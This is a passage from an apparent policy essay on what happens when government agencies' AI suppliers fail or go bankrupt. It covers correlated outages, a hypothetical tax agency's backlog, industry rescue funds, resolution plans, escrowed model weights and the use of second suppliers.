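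This outage is a useful warning about backup systems, though it is weak evidence of what a long failure would do, because a few hours without AI would be only a nuisance for most public bodies. Suppose an agency uses two suppliers, each down 1% of the time. If their outages are unrelated, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's outages come from a shared cause, such as a cloud company they both use, both will be down together for at least 8.8 hours a year. The second supplier still helps a great deal, but much less than the agency might expect.

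Restructuring a supplier's finances would not fix a defect in its model, and the same defect may affect every organisation that uses the model. If a new version misreads a common tax form, keeping it running will produce more mistakes, so users need to be able to go back to an earlier version or do the work another way. A failing bank is different because its basic services are usually sound and the problem is its losses.

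### Who would pay for the service

Unlike the largest banks, AI developers do not have to issue bail-in bonds, but their shareholders and lenders would still bear losses in an ordinary bankruptcy. The bigger problem is that a developer may keep losing money even after its debts are gone. The table shows a hypothetical developer.

| $ billion a year | Before | After cancelling its debts | After also stopping work on new models |
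|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of running existing models | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Cost of developing new models | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Interest | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit or loss | −5 | −3 | 4 |

Cancelling the debts is not enough to save this company, but it could support itself for a while if it stopped developing new models and only ran its existing ones. Customers would then have time to leave before the models fell too far behind. But if running the existing models cost $11 billion, the company would lose money every month even with no debts and no research, and someone would have to cover the difference or the service would stop.

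At UKCloud, customers and the government paid to keep the service running, but the industry could pay instead. A proposal published by Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them caused but could not pay for. It is modelled on the American associations that pay the claims of insolvent insurers. The proposal is about compensation, but a similar industry fund could keep a bankrupt supplier's service running. Careful companies would object to paying for a reckless competitor. The fund might also be too small, as Denmark's bank-financed rescue fund was in 2008, especially if a slump hit several contributors at once.

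### A tax agency loses its only supplier

Suppose a tax agency uses AI to check 10,000 refund claims a day, and its staff can check only 2,000 without it. The agency pays its AI supplier £2 million a month. The supplier becomes insolvent, and events roughly follow the timetable of the UKCloud collapse. The price rises sevenfold after two weeks, public funding ends after six weeks, and moving to a new supplier takes three months. The agency might have no substitute ready, or it might already send a small share of its claims to a second supplier and have reserved enough capacity there for all of them.

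| Day | No tested substitute | Tested substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A court appoints a liquidator. The service continues while the agency looks for a new supplier | The agency begins moving claims to the second supplier |
| 7 | The agency is still comparing suppliers | The second supplier handles every claim |
| 14 | The liquidator raises the price to £14 million a month | The agency has already left |
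| 42 | Public funding ends and the service stops. Unchecked claims rise by 8,000 a day | Work continues as normal |
| 90 | The new system starts, with 384,000 claims waiting | Work continues as normal |
| 282 | The agency finally clears the backlog | Work continues as normal |

The last date assumes that the new system can check 12,000 claims a day, which reduces the backlog by only 2,000 a day. An interruption of less than seven weeks therefore delays some refunds for months afterwards.

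The government could avoid the backlog by keeping the insolvent supplier open until day 90. This would cost £14 million a month instead of £2 million, or an extra £36 million over three months. If a second supplier charges £300,000 a month to stand by, £36 million would pay for ten years of standby. On those figures alone, a standby contract saves money only if the agency expects a failure more than once a decade. A stronger argument for the contract is that the agency could also use it during a long outage, a dispute or a sudden withdrawal, when the government might be unable to restore the old service however much it spent.

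A resolution law could help the unprepared agency by requiring the supplier to keep its service running at the old price until day 90. Someone would still have to provide the £36 million, and if the supplier were abroad, the agency would need a foreign court or government to cooperate. The standby contract could also fail, because the second supplier may have promised the same spare computers to several customers, which a test with a few hundred claims would not reveal.

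### Resolution plans, stored copies and second suppliers

A government could require critical AI suppliers to write resolution plans like those of large banks. Each plan would list the computers, staff, contracts and data needed to keep a model running for 90 days, and name who would run it if the company failed. Writing the plan would be fairly cheap, but a credible plan would need cash behind it. The invented developer above, which spends $6 billion a year on running its models, would have to set aside about $1.5 billion to cover 90 days.

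The main objection is that officials may not trust the plan in a crisis. The Swiss authorities had a plan for Credit Suisse and chose not to use it. Rehearsals could help. The British rules in the PRA's *Critical third parties* already provide for exercises that simulate severe but plausible incidents at a supplier. Regulators could add a bankruptcy exercise in which another organisation actually takes over a model for a day.

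Developers could also leave a copy of their weights and the software that runs them with a trusted custodian, who would release it if the developer went out of business. Storing the copy would cost very little, but protecting it and reserving computers to run it would be expensive. The strongest objection is security, because every extra copy gives thieves another target. A developer would also be reluctant to hand over its most valuable asset. The custodian would need each new version, and a government might prefer to limit the scheme to models that run its most important services. The Pentagon's experience suggests this could work on a secure network, since Anthropic said it could not shut down a model once the military had installed it.

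Using several suppliers requires the least new law. DORA already requires financial firms to plan and test how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function, and governments could require the same of their own agencies. The agencies would have to pay for standby capacity, keep staff familiar with each system and repeat their tests whenever a model changed. Even then, the suppliers might all rely on the same cloud company or run short of money in the same slump.

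For the tax agency, an open-weight model on its own computers may be the best second supplier. It would be less capable than the leading models and the agency would have to maintain it, but the agency could keep using it even if its developer went bankrupt. The agency could run it on a few computers and use it only for the simplest claims. If it checked 5,000 claims a day while staff checked another 2,000, the backlog on day 90 would be 144,000 instead of 384,000.
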